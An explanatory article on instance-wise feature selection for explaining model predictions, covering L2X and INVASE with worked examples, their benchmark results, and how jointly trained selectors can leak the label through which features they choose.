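# Surrogate models that select features to explain a prediction, and whether their explanations are faithful

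## Explaining a prediction by choosing a few of its inputs

Instance-wise feature selection explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by picking out the small set of features that matters for that prediction. A feature is one item of the model's input, such as a measurement, a word or a pixel. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea under this name, together with L2X, a method that trains a neural network to pick the features. Ordinary feature selection, which is older and coarser, gives one list of useful features for a whole dataset.

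Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the risk of death for patients who arrive with chest pain. The model takes twenty measurements from a patient's record, including age, blood pressure, findings from a heart scan and a chest X-ray, and the blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks out of injured heart muscle. The staff use the model as a black box, meaning that they can enter any record and see the probability it returns, but they do not look at the computation in between.

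A single list of important measurements for all patients would serve the staff badly, because different patients need different measurements. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging shows how severe the disease is, and so how likely the patient is to die. If troponin is normal, the pain may not come from the heart, and a chest X-ray may be the better guide.

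Methods like L2X use two networks alongside the black box. The selector takes the patient's whole record and outputs a mask, here a list of twenty zeros and ones that marks each measurement as kept (1) or dropped (0). The surrogate predicts the patient's outcome or the black box's output from only the kept measurements. For a patient with raised troponin, the mask might keep troponin, the heart scan and age, and the doctor would get those three values as the explanation.

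The black box cannot replace the surrogate, because it requires all twenty numbers. Someone could fill in missing numbers with zeros, but Jethani and colleagues point out that the resulting records would be unlike those in the black box's training data, and nobody knows what it would return for them.

### The smallest sufficient subset

Write x for the patient's full record, y for the outcome, S for a set of measurements and x_S for their values. The goal is the smallest S for which

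p(y | x_S) = p(y | x).

Anyone who knew only the values in S would then give the same odds as someone with the full record. Jethani and colleagues defined the goal this way in 2021, and *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) still starts from that definition. The 2021 definition allows p to describe either how patients actually fare or the probabilities that the black box outputs. This choice determines whether S is a claim about medicine or about the black box, which may be wrong about the medicine.

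On real data the equation will rarely hold exactly for a small S, since almost every measurement shifts the probability a little, so practical methods relax it. Some fix the number of features in advance and look for the best set of that size. Others subtract a penalty for every feature they keep, so a measurement is included only if it improves the score by more than the penalty. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that many explanation methods solve one of these two problems, even if they were originally described differently.

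Testing the measurements one at a time and keeping those that score well can miss S altogether. For example, Chen and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on the product of two features. Together the two features contain all the available information about the label, but neither contains any on its own.

Choosing a subset of inputs requires a score for how well the subset predicts. The usual score is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gave to the actual outcome. If a patient dies, a surrogate that gave death a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 scores −2.30. When the target is the black box's output, the score doesn't require an observed outcome. It is a weighted average of the logarithms of the surrogate's probabilities for all possible outcomes, where the weights are the black box's probabilities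 for those outcomes.

Suppose the black box puts the risk of death at 0.9. A surrogate that also outputs 0.9 scores 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, which is about −0.33. An output of 0.5 scores −0.69, and 0.99 scores −0.47. An output of 0.9 scores higher than any other. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when, as here, stating the true distribution gives a better expected score than stating any other.

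The expected log-likelihood can therefore be used both to train the surrogate and to rank subsets. For a given subset S, maximizing it moves the surrogate towards p(y | x_S). It also ranks subsets, because the expected drop in log-likelihood from using x_S instead of x equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S). This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. Ellinson and colleagues give the derivation. The log-likelihood of the full record does not depend on S, so the subset with the highest expected log-likelihood also comes closest to satisfying the equation above.

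### Why train a selector at all

One could search for S separately for each patient, but an exact search would have to score all 2^20 subsets of the twenty measurements, a little over a million. Fixing the size of S at four reduces this to 4,845 subsets, but an image of 28 by 28 pixels still has more than 15 billion subsets of four pixels.

Some popular methods sample instead of searching exhaustively. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs. Kernel SHAP divides the prediction among the features by estimating how much each one adds, on average, when it joins a group of others. Chen and colleagues note that both methods still need thousands of runs of the black box for every prediction they explain. A trained selector needs only one pass through one network. The computation moves into training, which happens once, so Jethani and colleagues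 call these methods amortized explanation methods. But the selector chooses a new patient's mask using a pattern it learned from other patients, without comparing alternative masks for the new patient.

### When features depend on each other

Evaluating p(y | x_S) requires deciding what the black box should receive in place of the missing values. Oh (2026) observes in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that every method that removes features has to choose a replacement. If the features depend on each other, different replacements give different answers, as a very small example can show.

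A simplified version of the hospital's record has two bits. The first is 1 if troponin is raised, and the second is 1 if the heart scan is abnormal. Each bit is 1 for half of the patients, and the two agree 90% of the time, so 45% of patients have both signs, 45% have neither, 5% have only raised troponin, and 5% have only an abnormal scan. The black box outputs 1, for high risk, only if both bits are 1. For a patient with both signs, suppose we keep the troponin bit and remove the scan bit.

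| What replaces the scan | Chance that the replacement is 1 | Expected output | Log-likelihood of the actual output, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draw from patients who also have raised troponin (conditional sampling) | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| A draw from all patients (marginal sampling) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

Every row has the same patient, black box and mask. The scan hardly matters under conditional sampling, so a method that tolerates a small loss would leave it out of the explanation, but it matters as much as any input can when the replacement is zero.

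These figures are all arithmetically correct. A zero in this record means that the scan came back normal, not that its result is missing. Marginal sampling pairs raised troponin with a normal scan in half of its draws, although only one in ten patients with raised troponin has a normal scan. Conditional sampling avoids such unusual records, but it draws the scan result based on troponin, so much of the scan's information remains after the scan is removed. Oh similarly says that marginal replacement can create unrealistic combinations, while conditional replacement changes the question.

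Researchers have defended both kinds of sampling on principle. Covert and colleagues prove that only conditional averaging extends a black box to subsets of features in a way that obeys the laws of probability under the true distribution of the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, prefer marginal sampling because they treat the inputs as causes of the program's output, and setting one input by hand does not change the others.

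The choice of replacement sometimes matters less, or not at all. If the two bits were independent, conditional and marginal sampling would both give 0.5, though replacing the missing bit with zero would still give 0. For a patient whose troponin is normal, keeping troponin gives an output of 0 under every replacement, because the black box needs both signs, so troponin alone satisfies the definition exactly. If that patient's scan is also normal, the scan alone satisfies it too. The smallest subset therefore need not be unique, and the definition does not determine which of the two to show the doctor.

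### When the choice depends on what it hides

So far we have treated the mask as given. In practice, the selector produces it after processing the whole record, including the measurements it then removes. The choice of features can therefore depend on values that the surrogate never receives, even when all the features are independent.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, give an example with two independent fair bits. The label is their sum. An honest prediction of the sum needs both bits, since a single bit always leaves two possible totals. Their selector never keeps more than one:

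| The two bits | Label | What the selector keeps | What the surrogate receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | the first | 1, blank |
| 0, 1 | 1 | the second | blank, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | the second | blank, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | neither | blank, blank |

Each row has a different entry in the last column, so a surrogate that has learned how the selector chooses features can recover both bits and the label without error, even though the selector removes 62.5% of the features on average. In the top row, for example, knowing that the first bit is 1 leaves the second equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing that the selector kept only the first bit shows that the second is 1.

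Oosterhuis and colleagues say that a selector has feature leakage when the distribution of the removed values given x_S differs from their distribution given both x_S and the fact that this selector chose S. When the choice of S provides more information about the label than the kept values do, this is usually called encoding.

The troponin example shows how this differs from correlation between features. If the selector always keeps troponin, its choice gives no information about the patient, and the best prediction for a patient with raised troponin is 0.9, which comes entirely from the correlation between troponin and the scan. If the selector keeps troponin alone only when both signs are present, a surrogate trained alongside it can output 1. The displayed explanation is the same single value in both cases. Choosing the mask at random would rule out the second case but leave the correlation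 between troponin and the scan unchanged.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A doctor who is given troponin, the heart scan and age as the explanation will probably agree with it, which is evidence about what doctors expect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language models, separates two properties that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction. A selector's explanation is faithful if it names the features that actually produced the output. Suppose the black box relies on the code of the ward that admitted the patient. An explanation that names the ward code would look absurd but be faithful, and it would be more useful to the hospital than the plausible but unfaithful list headed by troponin.

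Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, might take the explanation for the model's real grounds. They also warn against asking people to grade faithfulness, since anyone able to do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they could tell from the highlights when the classifier was right, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on its answers.

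Using a selector with a surrogate adds a difficulty, because the explanation now has two predictors to be faithful to, the surrogate and the black box. The surrogate may closely match the black box's probabilities but compute them differently, for instance by inferring the scan result from the mask. So a close match between their outputs is fairly weak evidence that the selected features are the ones the black box relied on.

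Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be strictly faithful, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it doesn't match the model. They prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. On that view, a selector might be reliable for patients with normal troponin and misleading for the rest.

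## The case for training selector and surrogate together: L2X and INVASE

Chen and colleagues wanted an explainer that would keep the features most informative about a model's output, run quickly and work on any model. They also wanted to avoid the common assumption that, near a given input, the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. None of the six earlier methods in their comparison met all these conditions. LIME and Kernel SHAP work on any model but are slow. DeepLIFT, saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation are fast because they pass a signal backwards through the network, but this requires access to its internals. A 2010 method that fits an approximation to the classifier and takes gradients of the approximation came closest, but it makes the same additive assumption as the other five.

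L2X's training objective comes from information theory, and the argument for training the two networks together comes out of the derivation.

### What "informative" means

The mutual information between two random quantities X and Y is

I(X; Y) = E[ log ( p(X, Y) / (p(X) p(Y)) ) ].

The mutual information between X and Y is zero when they are independent, and it is larger the more knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals the entropy of Y minus the average entropy of Y once X is known, where entropy is the expected value of log 1/p.

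In the earlier two-bit hospital record, troponin and the scan agree for 90% of patients, and the black box outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. The output is 1 for 45% of patients, so its entropy is 0.688 in natural logarithms. For the half of patients with normal troponin, the output is always 0, so knowing troponin leaves no uncertainty. For the other half, the output is 1 with probability 0.9, which has an entropy of 0.325. The average remaining entropy is 0.163, so troponin's mutual information with the output is 0.526, about three quarters of the 0.688 that the two bits provide together.

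In L2X, an explainer of size k is a rule that takes a record x and returns k features, or a probability distribution over sets of k features. The user chooses k. The aim is to find the rule that maximizes I(X_S; Y), where Y is the black box's output and S is the set of features the rule selects for X.

Theorem 1 in the L2X paper gives the best rule. For each record, it picks the S that minimizes

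E[ log 1/p(Y | x_S) | x ],

where the expectation is over the black box's output for the full record. The quantity log 1/p is also the length of an efficient code for an event of probability p. The best features are therefore the ones that would leave the shortest message to send, on average, to someone who already had those features and wanted to know the black box's output.

With k = 1, the costs for the two-bit record are easy to write out:

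| Troponin, scan | Share of patients | Black box's output | Cost of keeping troponin | Cost of keeping the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 1, 0 | 5% | 0 | 2.303 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 2.303 |
| 0, 0 | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always keeping troponin gives an average loss of 0.163. The rule in Theorem 1 keeps the scan for patients in the second row and troponin for those in the third, which reduces the average loss to 0.047. In the other two rows it may keep either. Choosing features separately for each patient therefore reduces the loss without lengthening the explanation.

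The proof has two steps. If a rule picks the subset with the lowest loss for every record, no other rule can have a lower average loss. Conversely, if a rule picks a subset with a higher loss for some group of records with non-zero probability, it can be improved on that group, so it was not optimal. Both steps calculate p(Y | x_S) as though S had been fixed before looking at the record, and the objection to joint training starts from this assumption.

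### From mutual information to a training objective

The mutual information splits into two parts:

I(X_S; Y) = E[ log p(Y | X_S) ] + constant.

The constant is the entropy of Y, which no choice of features can change, so only the first part matters. But for a realistic black box, nobody knows p(Y | x_S). Calculating it would require averaging the black box's outputs over all the records that share the values x_S, weighted by how likely each record is.

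Chen and colleagues replace the unknown distribution with an approximation Q_S(Y | x_S), which the surrogate supplies. For any S and x_S,

E[ log p(Y | x_S) ] ≥ E[ log Q_S(Y | x_S) ],

where Y follows p(Y | x_S) on both sides, and the two sides are equal only if Q_S is the true distribution. The inequality holds because the log-likelihood is a strictly proper score. A poor surrogate makes the features look less informative than they are, and on this argument no surrogate can make them look more informative.

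The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound: a quantity that never exceeds the target and that a better approximation brings closer to it. L2X maximizes the bound over both the selector and the surrogate:

maximize E[ log Q_S(Y | X_S) ], with S chosen by the selector.

The selector and surrogate can be trained together because improving either one increases the same bound. A better surrogate tightens the bound when the selector is fixed, and a better selector raises it when the surrogate is fixed. One gradient step can therefore update both networks.

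Joint training also has a practical appeal, because the surrogate has to be accurate only on the subsets that the selector proposes. A 400-word review has about 26 billion billion subsets of ten words, each with its own conditional distribution. If the surrogate were trained in advance on arbitrary subsets, most of its training would be on words like "the" and "of".

Storing a separate Q_S for every subset is infeasible, so L2X uses a single network, g, for all of them. The input to g is the full record with removed values set to zero. L2X first represents a discrete feature, such as a word, as a vector of numbers, and removes it by setting the whole vector to zero. Unlike the black box, g trains on records with these zeros, so it can learn what to predict when values are missing.

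### Making the choice of features trainable

Gradient-based training adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it would affect the score. A hard choice of features provides no useful gradient for the selector, because a tiny change in the selector's parameters usually leaves the chosen features unchanged. L2X avoids this problem with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the hard random choice with a soft one.

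Suppose the selector assigns three features the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we want to sample one feature. For each feature, we draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise term G = −log(−log u), and add G to the logarithm of the feature's probability. We then select the feature with the largest total. This procedure selects each feature with exactly its assigned probability. If the three values of u are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, the totals are −0.61, 0.30 and −1.80, so we select the second feature.

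The soft version divides the totals by a temperature τ, exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1:

C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ).

At τ = 1 the three features in the example get weights of 0.27, 0.65 and 0.08. At τ = 0.1, the value used in all the L2X experiments, the second feature gets 0.9999 and the others almost nothing. The result is close to a hard choice, but it still varies smoothly with the selector's parameters. The randomness now comes from the u's, which do not depend on those parameters, so ordinary backpropagation can calculate the gradient.

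An explanation needs k features, so L2X makes k independent soft draws from the same probabilities and gives each feature the largest weight it received in any draw. The resulting list of weights, V, replaces the mask during training. Because the draws are independent, they can pick the same feature more than once, and V then keeps fewer than k features. With k = 2 and the probabilities above, this happens 38% of the time. Chen and colleagues accept this because drawing k distinct features is harder to approximate smoothly.

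Multiplying V by the record, feature by feature, gives the surrogate's input. The final objective is

maximize E[ Σ_y p(y | X) log g(V ⊙ X, y) ],

where ⊙ is the feature-by-feature product, p(y | X) is the black box's probability for class y and g(·, y) is the surrogate's. Each training step takes a batch of records, queries the black box for its probabilities, draws the noise and updates both networks. The records do not need labels.

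L2X adds no noise when it explains a new record. The selector scores every feature, and the k highest-scoring features form the explanation. The same record therefore always gets the same explanation, and the scores also rank the features within it.

### INVASE: letting the number of features vary

L2X gives every patient the same number of features. If k is four and one measurement would settle the matter, the other three are padding. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, removed this restriction. A literature survey on Pranoy Panda's website, *INVASE* (2021), sets out their algorithm in detail. The selector minimizes

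E[ KL( p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S) ) + λ |S| ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, |S| is the number of selected features and λ is the price of each one. A patient whose prognosis depends on five measurements can get all five if λ is low enough.

For each feature, INVASE's selector outputs a separate probability of keeping it. During training, it tosses one biased coin per feature, independently of the others. If p_i is the probability of keeping feature i and s_i is 1 or 0 according to the coin, the probability of a whole mask is

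π(s) = Π_i p_i^{s_i} (1 − p_i)^{1 − s_i}.

Twenty numbers thus describe a distribution over the million or so possible masks.

INVASE has no soft version of the mask. It uses the score-function gradient, which reinforcement learning also relies on to train systems that make discrete choices. The expected loss is the sum over masks of π(s) times the loss ℓ(s). Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

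∇ Σ_s π(s) ℓ(s) = E[ ℓ(s) ∇ log π(s) ].

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few draws are enough to estimate it, and the estimate doesn't require differentiating through the mask. In reinforcement learning terms, the selector is an actor, which chooses the features, and the surrogate is a critic, which evaluates that choice.

These estimates are noisy. A patient who dies unexpectedly produces a large loss under every mask, which would cause a large update to the selector unrelated to the features it chose. INVASE therefore trains a third network, the baseline, which predicts the outcome from the full record. The selector's loss is the surrogate's loss minus the baseline's, plus a penalty for the features selected.

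Suppose a patient died, the baseline gave death a probability of 0.9, and λ is 0.1. With a mask that keeps troponin and the scan, the surrogate outputs 0.8, and the loss is 0.22 − 0.11 + 0.2, or about 0.32. With a mask that keeps age and blood pressure, it outputs 0.3, and the loss is about 1.30. Each update lowers the probability of the mask that was drawn, but the push against the second mask is four times as strong, so over many draws the selector shifts towards the first. Subtracting the baseline's loss does not bias the gradient, because that loss is the same for all masks and ∇ log π averages to zero.

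Chen and colleagues had considered this kind of gradient for L2X but preferred Gumbel-softmax, which in practice gives less noisy estimates. INVASE's penalty weight, λ, is also hard to set. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, point out that in the original INVASE experiments a large λ always produced a selector that selected no features.

Unlike L2X's surrogate, INVASE's receives the mask as a separate input alongside the kept values. This lets it distinguish a removed value from a real zero, but also gives it the list of chosen features directly. INVASE also trains all three of its networks on observed labels, whereas L2X trains on the black box's outputs. In its original form, INVASE therefore selects features that predict the outcome, not features that explain a black box.

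### L2X's experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four synthetic datasets, where they knew which features mattered because they had written the labeling rules. Each input had ten features, nearly all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. In the first dataset, the label depends on the product of two features. In the second, called "orange skin", it depends on the sum of the squares of four features. In the third, it depends on the sum of four terms, one per feature, including a sine wave with an amplitude of 100. In the fourth, the first feature determines whether the label follows the second rule or the third, and each rule uses its own group of four features.

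In the L2X experiments, the black box was a network with three hidden layers, trained separately on each dataset. L2X, LIME, Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT and two gradient-based methods then ranked the features for 10,000 inputs. L2X was given the number of truly relevant features. The methods were scored by the median rank of the relevant features for each input. With four relevant features, a perfect ranking puts them in places 1 to 4, so the median is 2.5.

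L2X did better than every other method on the third and fourth datasets. It tied for best with DeepLIFT and SHAP on the first. All the methods were nearly perfect on the orange skin dataset, where L2X and LIME varied least from input to input.

These results only modestly support the complaint about additive methods. The product dataset is the clearest case of features that work only in combination, and two additive methods did as well as L2X on it. L2X won on the third dataset, but the rule there is itself a sum of one term per feature, so its advantage must come from something other than handling combinations. It may come from learning across many inputs, since a steep sine wave can easily throw off a local method.

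A method can also get a perfect median rank on the switch dataset while ranking the switch last. Each input has five relevant features: the switch and the four features it activates. A perfect ranking gives them a median rank of 3. If a method puts the four activated features first and the switch tenth, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the median is still 3. L2X's good score on this dataset therefore doesn't show that it ever selects the switch.

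The speed results are clearer. On a single Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor, L2X explained the 10,000 inputs faster than any other method, and SHAP and LIME were the slowest. L2X was still much faster than those two when its training time was included. Its lead grows with the number of inputs because it trains only once, so the comparison would look quite different for a hospital that wanted to explain only five predictions.

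The other experiments used real text and images. The text came from IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative and averaging 231 words. The first black box was a convolutional network that classified about 90% of test reviews correctly, and L2X had to pick the ten most important words in each review. The second was a recurrent network that processed each review sentence by sentence. It was about as accurate, and L2X had to pick one sentence per review. For images, the black box distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy. L2X divided each image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and picked four patches.

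To score the selections, Chen and colleagues set everything else in the input to zero, ran the black box again and counted how often its answer stayed the same. They called this post-hoc accuracy. (Inputs with most of their content blanked out are not what the black box trained on, which is one of several problems with the measure.)

| Task | What L2X kept | Post-hoc accuracy | Agreement between human readers and the black box |
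|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, by word | 10 words | just over 90% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, by sentence | 1 sentence | 84–85% | 77.4% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

Ten words out of a couple of hundred, or 8% of an image, were usually enough to reproduce the black box's answer. But each task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the black box half of the time. The results table covers only L2X, so it doesn't show whether ten words picked by LIME, or the ten most emotional words in the review, would have done as well.

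For the last column, paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw only the selected words or sentence and judged whether the review was positive or negative. Selected words that were next to each other in the review, such as "not good at all", stayed together. Several workers judged each of 500 reviews, and Chen and colleagues compared their average judgment with the black box's prediction.

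The agreement of 84.4% for ten words was slightly higher than the 83.3% that an earlier study had found for people who read the whole review. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the words help people understand the model. But the comparison is shaky. Some selections seemed neutral to the workers, because they contained either no sentiment or a balance of positive and negative words, and these reviews were put in neither class when the accuracy was computed. If they were left out of the calculation altogether, the 84.4% excludes some of the hardest cases. The test also mostly measures plausibility, since people can infer the sentiment from words like "boring" whether or not the network relied on them.

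### INVASE's experiments

Yoon and colleagues used six synthetic datasets, Syn1 to Syn6, which became a standard test for later methods. Each has 11 independent, normally distributed features, with 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. The label depends on the product of features 1 and 2 in Syn1, on the squares of features 3 to 6 in Syn2, and on a mixed function of features 7 to 10 in Syn3. In Syn4 to Syn6, the sign of feature 11, the control-flow feature, determines which of two earlier rules applies. Syn4 uses the Syn1 rule when feature 11 is negative and the Syn2 rule otherwise. Syn5 switches between the Syn1 and Syn3 rules in the same way, and Syn6 between the Syn2 and Syn3 rules.

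They reported two measures. The true positive rate is the share of the relevant features that a method selects, and the false discovery rate is the share of its selected features that are irrelevant. They then repeated the experiment with 89 further features of pure noise. Peng, Fang and Li (2023), in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, reprint the original figures, here in percent with the true positive rate first:

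| Dataset | INVASE, 11 features | L2X, 11 features | INVASE, 100 features | L2X, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 6.1 / 93.9 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 81.4 / 18.6 |
| Syn3 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 100 / 0 | 57.7 / 42.3 |
| Syn4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 66.3 / 40.5 | 48.5 / 46.5 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 73.2 / 23.7 | 35.4 / 60.8 |
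| Syn6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 90.5 / 15.4 | 66.3 / 33.7 |

INVASE matched or beat L2X on every dataset. LIME and SHAP did well on Syn2 and Syn3 but poorly on the datasets with a switch. On Syn4 with 11 features, LIME found 40.7% of the relevant features and SHAP found 65.2%. A tree-based method that selects one list of features for the whole dataset was perfect on the first three datasets but fell to between 55% and 60% on the last three. This is good evidence that the switch datasets need a separate selection for each input.

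Part of INVASE's lead comes from its ability to vary the number of features it selects for each input. In Syn4 and Syn5, three features are relevant for half of the inputs and five for the other half. A method that always picks four can at best find 90% of the relevant features on average, with a false discovery rate of 12.5%. L2X did much worse than that. In Syn6, five features are relevant for every input, so a fixed k is no disadvantage, but INVASE was still ahead.

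The largest gap is on Syn1 with 100 features, where L2X did little better than picking two features at random. Neither of the two relevant features helps predict the label without the other, and there are 4,950 possible pairs, so a selector limited to two features will almost never try the right pair early in training. INVASE flips a separate coin for each feature, so it can keep many features at first. If each feature has an even chance of being kept, a quarter of the masks include both relevant features. That probably explains the gap, and it would be an advantage of INVASE's search rather than of its objective.

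The figures for L2X come from a paper that introduced a competing method, and INVASE's results on the hardest tests are not very stable. When Sun and Wang reran INVASE on Syn4 with 100 features, it found 27.0% of the relevant features instead of 66.3%. Yoon and colleagues also applied INVASE to real data, including photographs of cats and dogs, but such data has no list of truly relevant features to check the selections against.

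Even good averages don't show which features a selector missed. On Syn5 with 11 features, INVASE selected almost no irrelevant features but missed about 15% of the relevant ones. A selector that always missed the switch but found every other relevant feature would have a true positive rate of 73.3% and no false discoveries. In a 2021 rerun, Jethani and colleagues counted the switch separately and found that both L2X and INVASE often left it out.

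## The objection: the choice of features can itself reveal the answer

L2X's derivation relies on p(y | x_S), the odds that someone would give if they knew the values in S and nothing else. The surrogate is never in that position. It trains only on sets that the selector chose after processing the whole record, and it adapts to those choices. The output that maximizes its score is therefore

p(y | x_S, S was chosen).

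Bayes' rule relates the two distributions:

p(y | x_S, S was chosen) = p(y | x_S) × P(S was chosen | x_S, y) / P(S was chosen | x_S).

The fraction is 1 if, among records with the same kept values, the selector chooses S equally often for every label. This condition holds when every record gets the same mask or when masks are random, but it usually fails when the selector tailors the mask to the record. Although the selector never receives the label, its choice can depend on the whole record, which predicts the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues use the equality of the two distributions to define a selector without label leakage. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) also defines encoding through conditional dependence.

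The two-bit hospital record is a counterexample to L2X's bound. The rule in Theorem 1 keeps the scan for patients who have only raised troponin, and troponin for patients who have only an abnormal scan. For patients with both signs it may keep either, so suppose it keeps troponin. The average loss was 0.047, and according to the theorem no rule can do better. But under this rule the selector keeps a raised troponin value only when the scan is abnormal too, so a jointly trained surrogate can output 1 instead of 0.9 when it sees one. That reduces its average loss to zero, which is below the supposed lower bound.

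Joint training bounds the combined information in the kept values and the selector's choice of those features. Chen and colleagues use the same symbol for the distribution conditioned on the values alone and the one conditioned on both, which makes the switch easy to miss.

### Three bits

A slightly larger example, with three independent fair bits a, b and c, shows the size of the effect. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9 and the opposite of a otherwise. If c = 0, the label depends on b in the same way. The selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but it never shows c.

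If only a = 1 is known, the probability of label 1 is 0.7. Half of the time c is 1 and the probability is 0.9, and the other half the label follows b, so the probability is 0.5. The same holds when only b is known. A surrogate that outputs p(y | x_S) would therefore output 0.7. The joint surrogate outputs 0.9 because it has trained only on bits that c pointed to, and those match the label 90% of the time.

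| Selector | Surrogate | Probability given to the shown value | How often the label matches it | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a | Honest | 0.7 | 70% | −0.611 |
| Shows a or b according to c | Honest | 0.7 | 90% | −0.441 |
| Shows a or b according to c | Joint | 0.9 | 90% | −0.325 |

The score in the last row, −0.325, is also the best possible score with all three bits. The label's entropy is 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), so under the joint objective, the one visible bit appears to carry 0.368 nats of information. A bit fixed in advance carries 0.082 nats.

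The two surrogates are equally accurate. The honest one in the middle row also predicts the shown value, so it is right 90% of the time too. It is less confident than it could be, but only the log-likelihood reflects this.

Hiding the mask from the surrogate wouldn't help either. Even if the surrogate received a single digit with no indication of whether it was a or b, its best output would still be 0.9, because the extra information comes from training on this selector's choices. In practice the mask is visible anyway. INVASE passes it to the surrogate directly, and L2X sets unselected features to zero, which reveals the mask when the features are continuous, since a real measurement is almost never exactly zero.

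With a price of λ per feature, as in INVASE, adding c to the selection costs λ and gains the joint surrogate nothing, so the joint objective drops c however low the price is. An honest surrogate would gain 0.116 from knowing c, and c would be worth keeping at any price below that. (When a and b happen to agree, showing both of them works as well as showing one of them with c. When they differ, only c will do.)

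### Commas and full stops

Researchers who work on text had run into this problem earlier. Since 2016 they have trained pairs of networks much like L2X's, an approach they call "rationalization". A selector extracts a few words from a text, and a second network classifies the text from those words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a failure called degeneration. Suppose the selector keeps only the first word of a text if the label is 0, and only the last word if it is 1. The selection is as short as possible and predicts the label perfectly, but it explains nothing. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a similar example in which the selector keeps only a comma for one class and only a full stop for the other.

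Ellinson and colleagues credit Jethani and colleagues with first identifying cases of this leakage in jointly trained networks, in 2021. The two text papers are older, but they give examples, whereas Jethani and colleagues give lemmas. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also states that any such pair of networks is at risk if the selector is powerful enough to work out the label itself.

The remedy in that paper is a third network, which tries to predict the label from the discarded words. The selector is penalized if this network does nearly as well as the one that gets the kept words. This catches the first-word/last-word code, because all the words that really express the label are discarded. It would not catch the selector in the three-bit example. When c = 1, the discarded bits are b and c, which together carry no information about the label, so the selector avoids the penalty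 even though it omits c.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, restate the gap for text and add an experiment. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no incentive to pick informative text, then trained a second network to classify the reviews from these fragments. The second network reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment.

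This result probably does not show that the selector is passing information. If the selector were using a code, the code should also work on new reviews, because the selector applies the same rule there. But the network trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, so it seems more likely that it had memorized fragments. The 58% may also be too low, because the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments. The result still matters for joint training, because a selector that gets its feedback from such a network will learn to favour whatever meaningless patterns the network has memorized.

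### How few features a code needs

Jethani and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that the optimum of the joint objective keeps at most one feature per record. The lemma assumes that a record's features completely determine its label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty rises with the number of selected features.

The proof constructs a code that gives each class its own mask. The D masks that keep exactly one feature, plus the one that keeps none, are enough to cover every class. The selector receives the whole record, so it can determine the class and output the matching mask. The surrogate looks up the class for that mask and predicts it with probability 1. These predictions are always correct, so the log-likelihood is at its maximum, and keeping a second feature would only increase the penalty.

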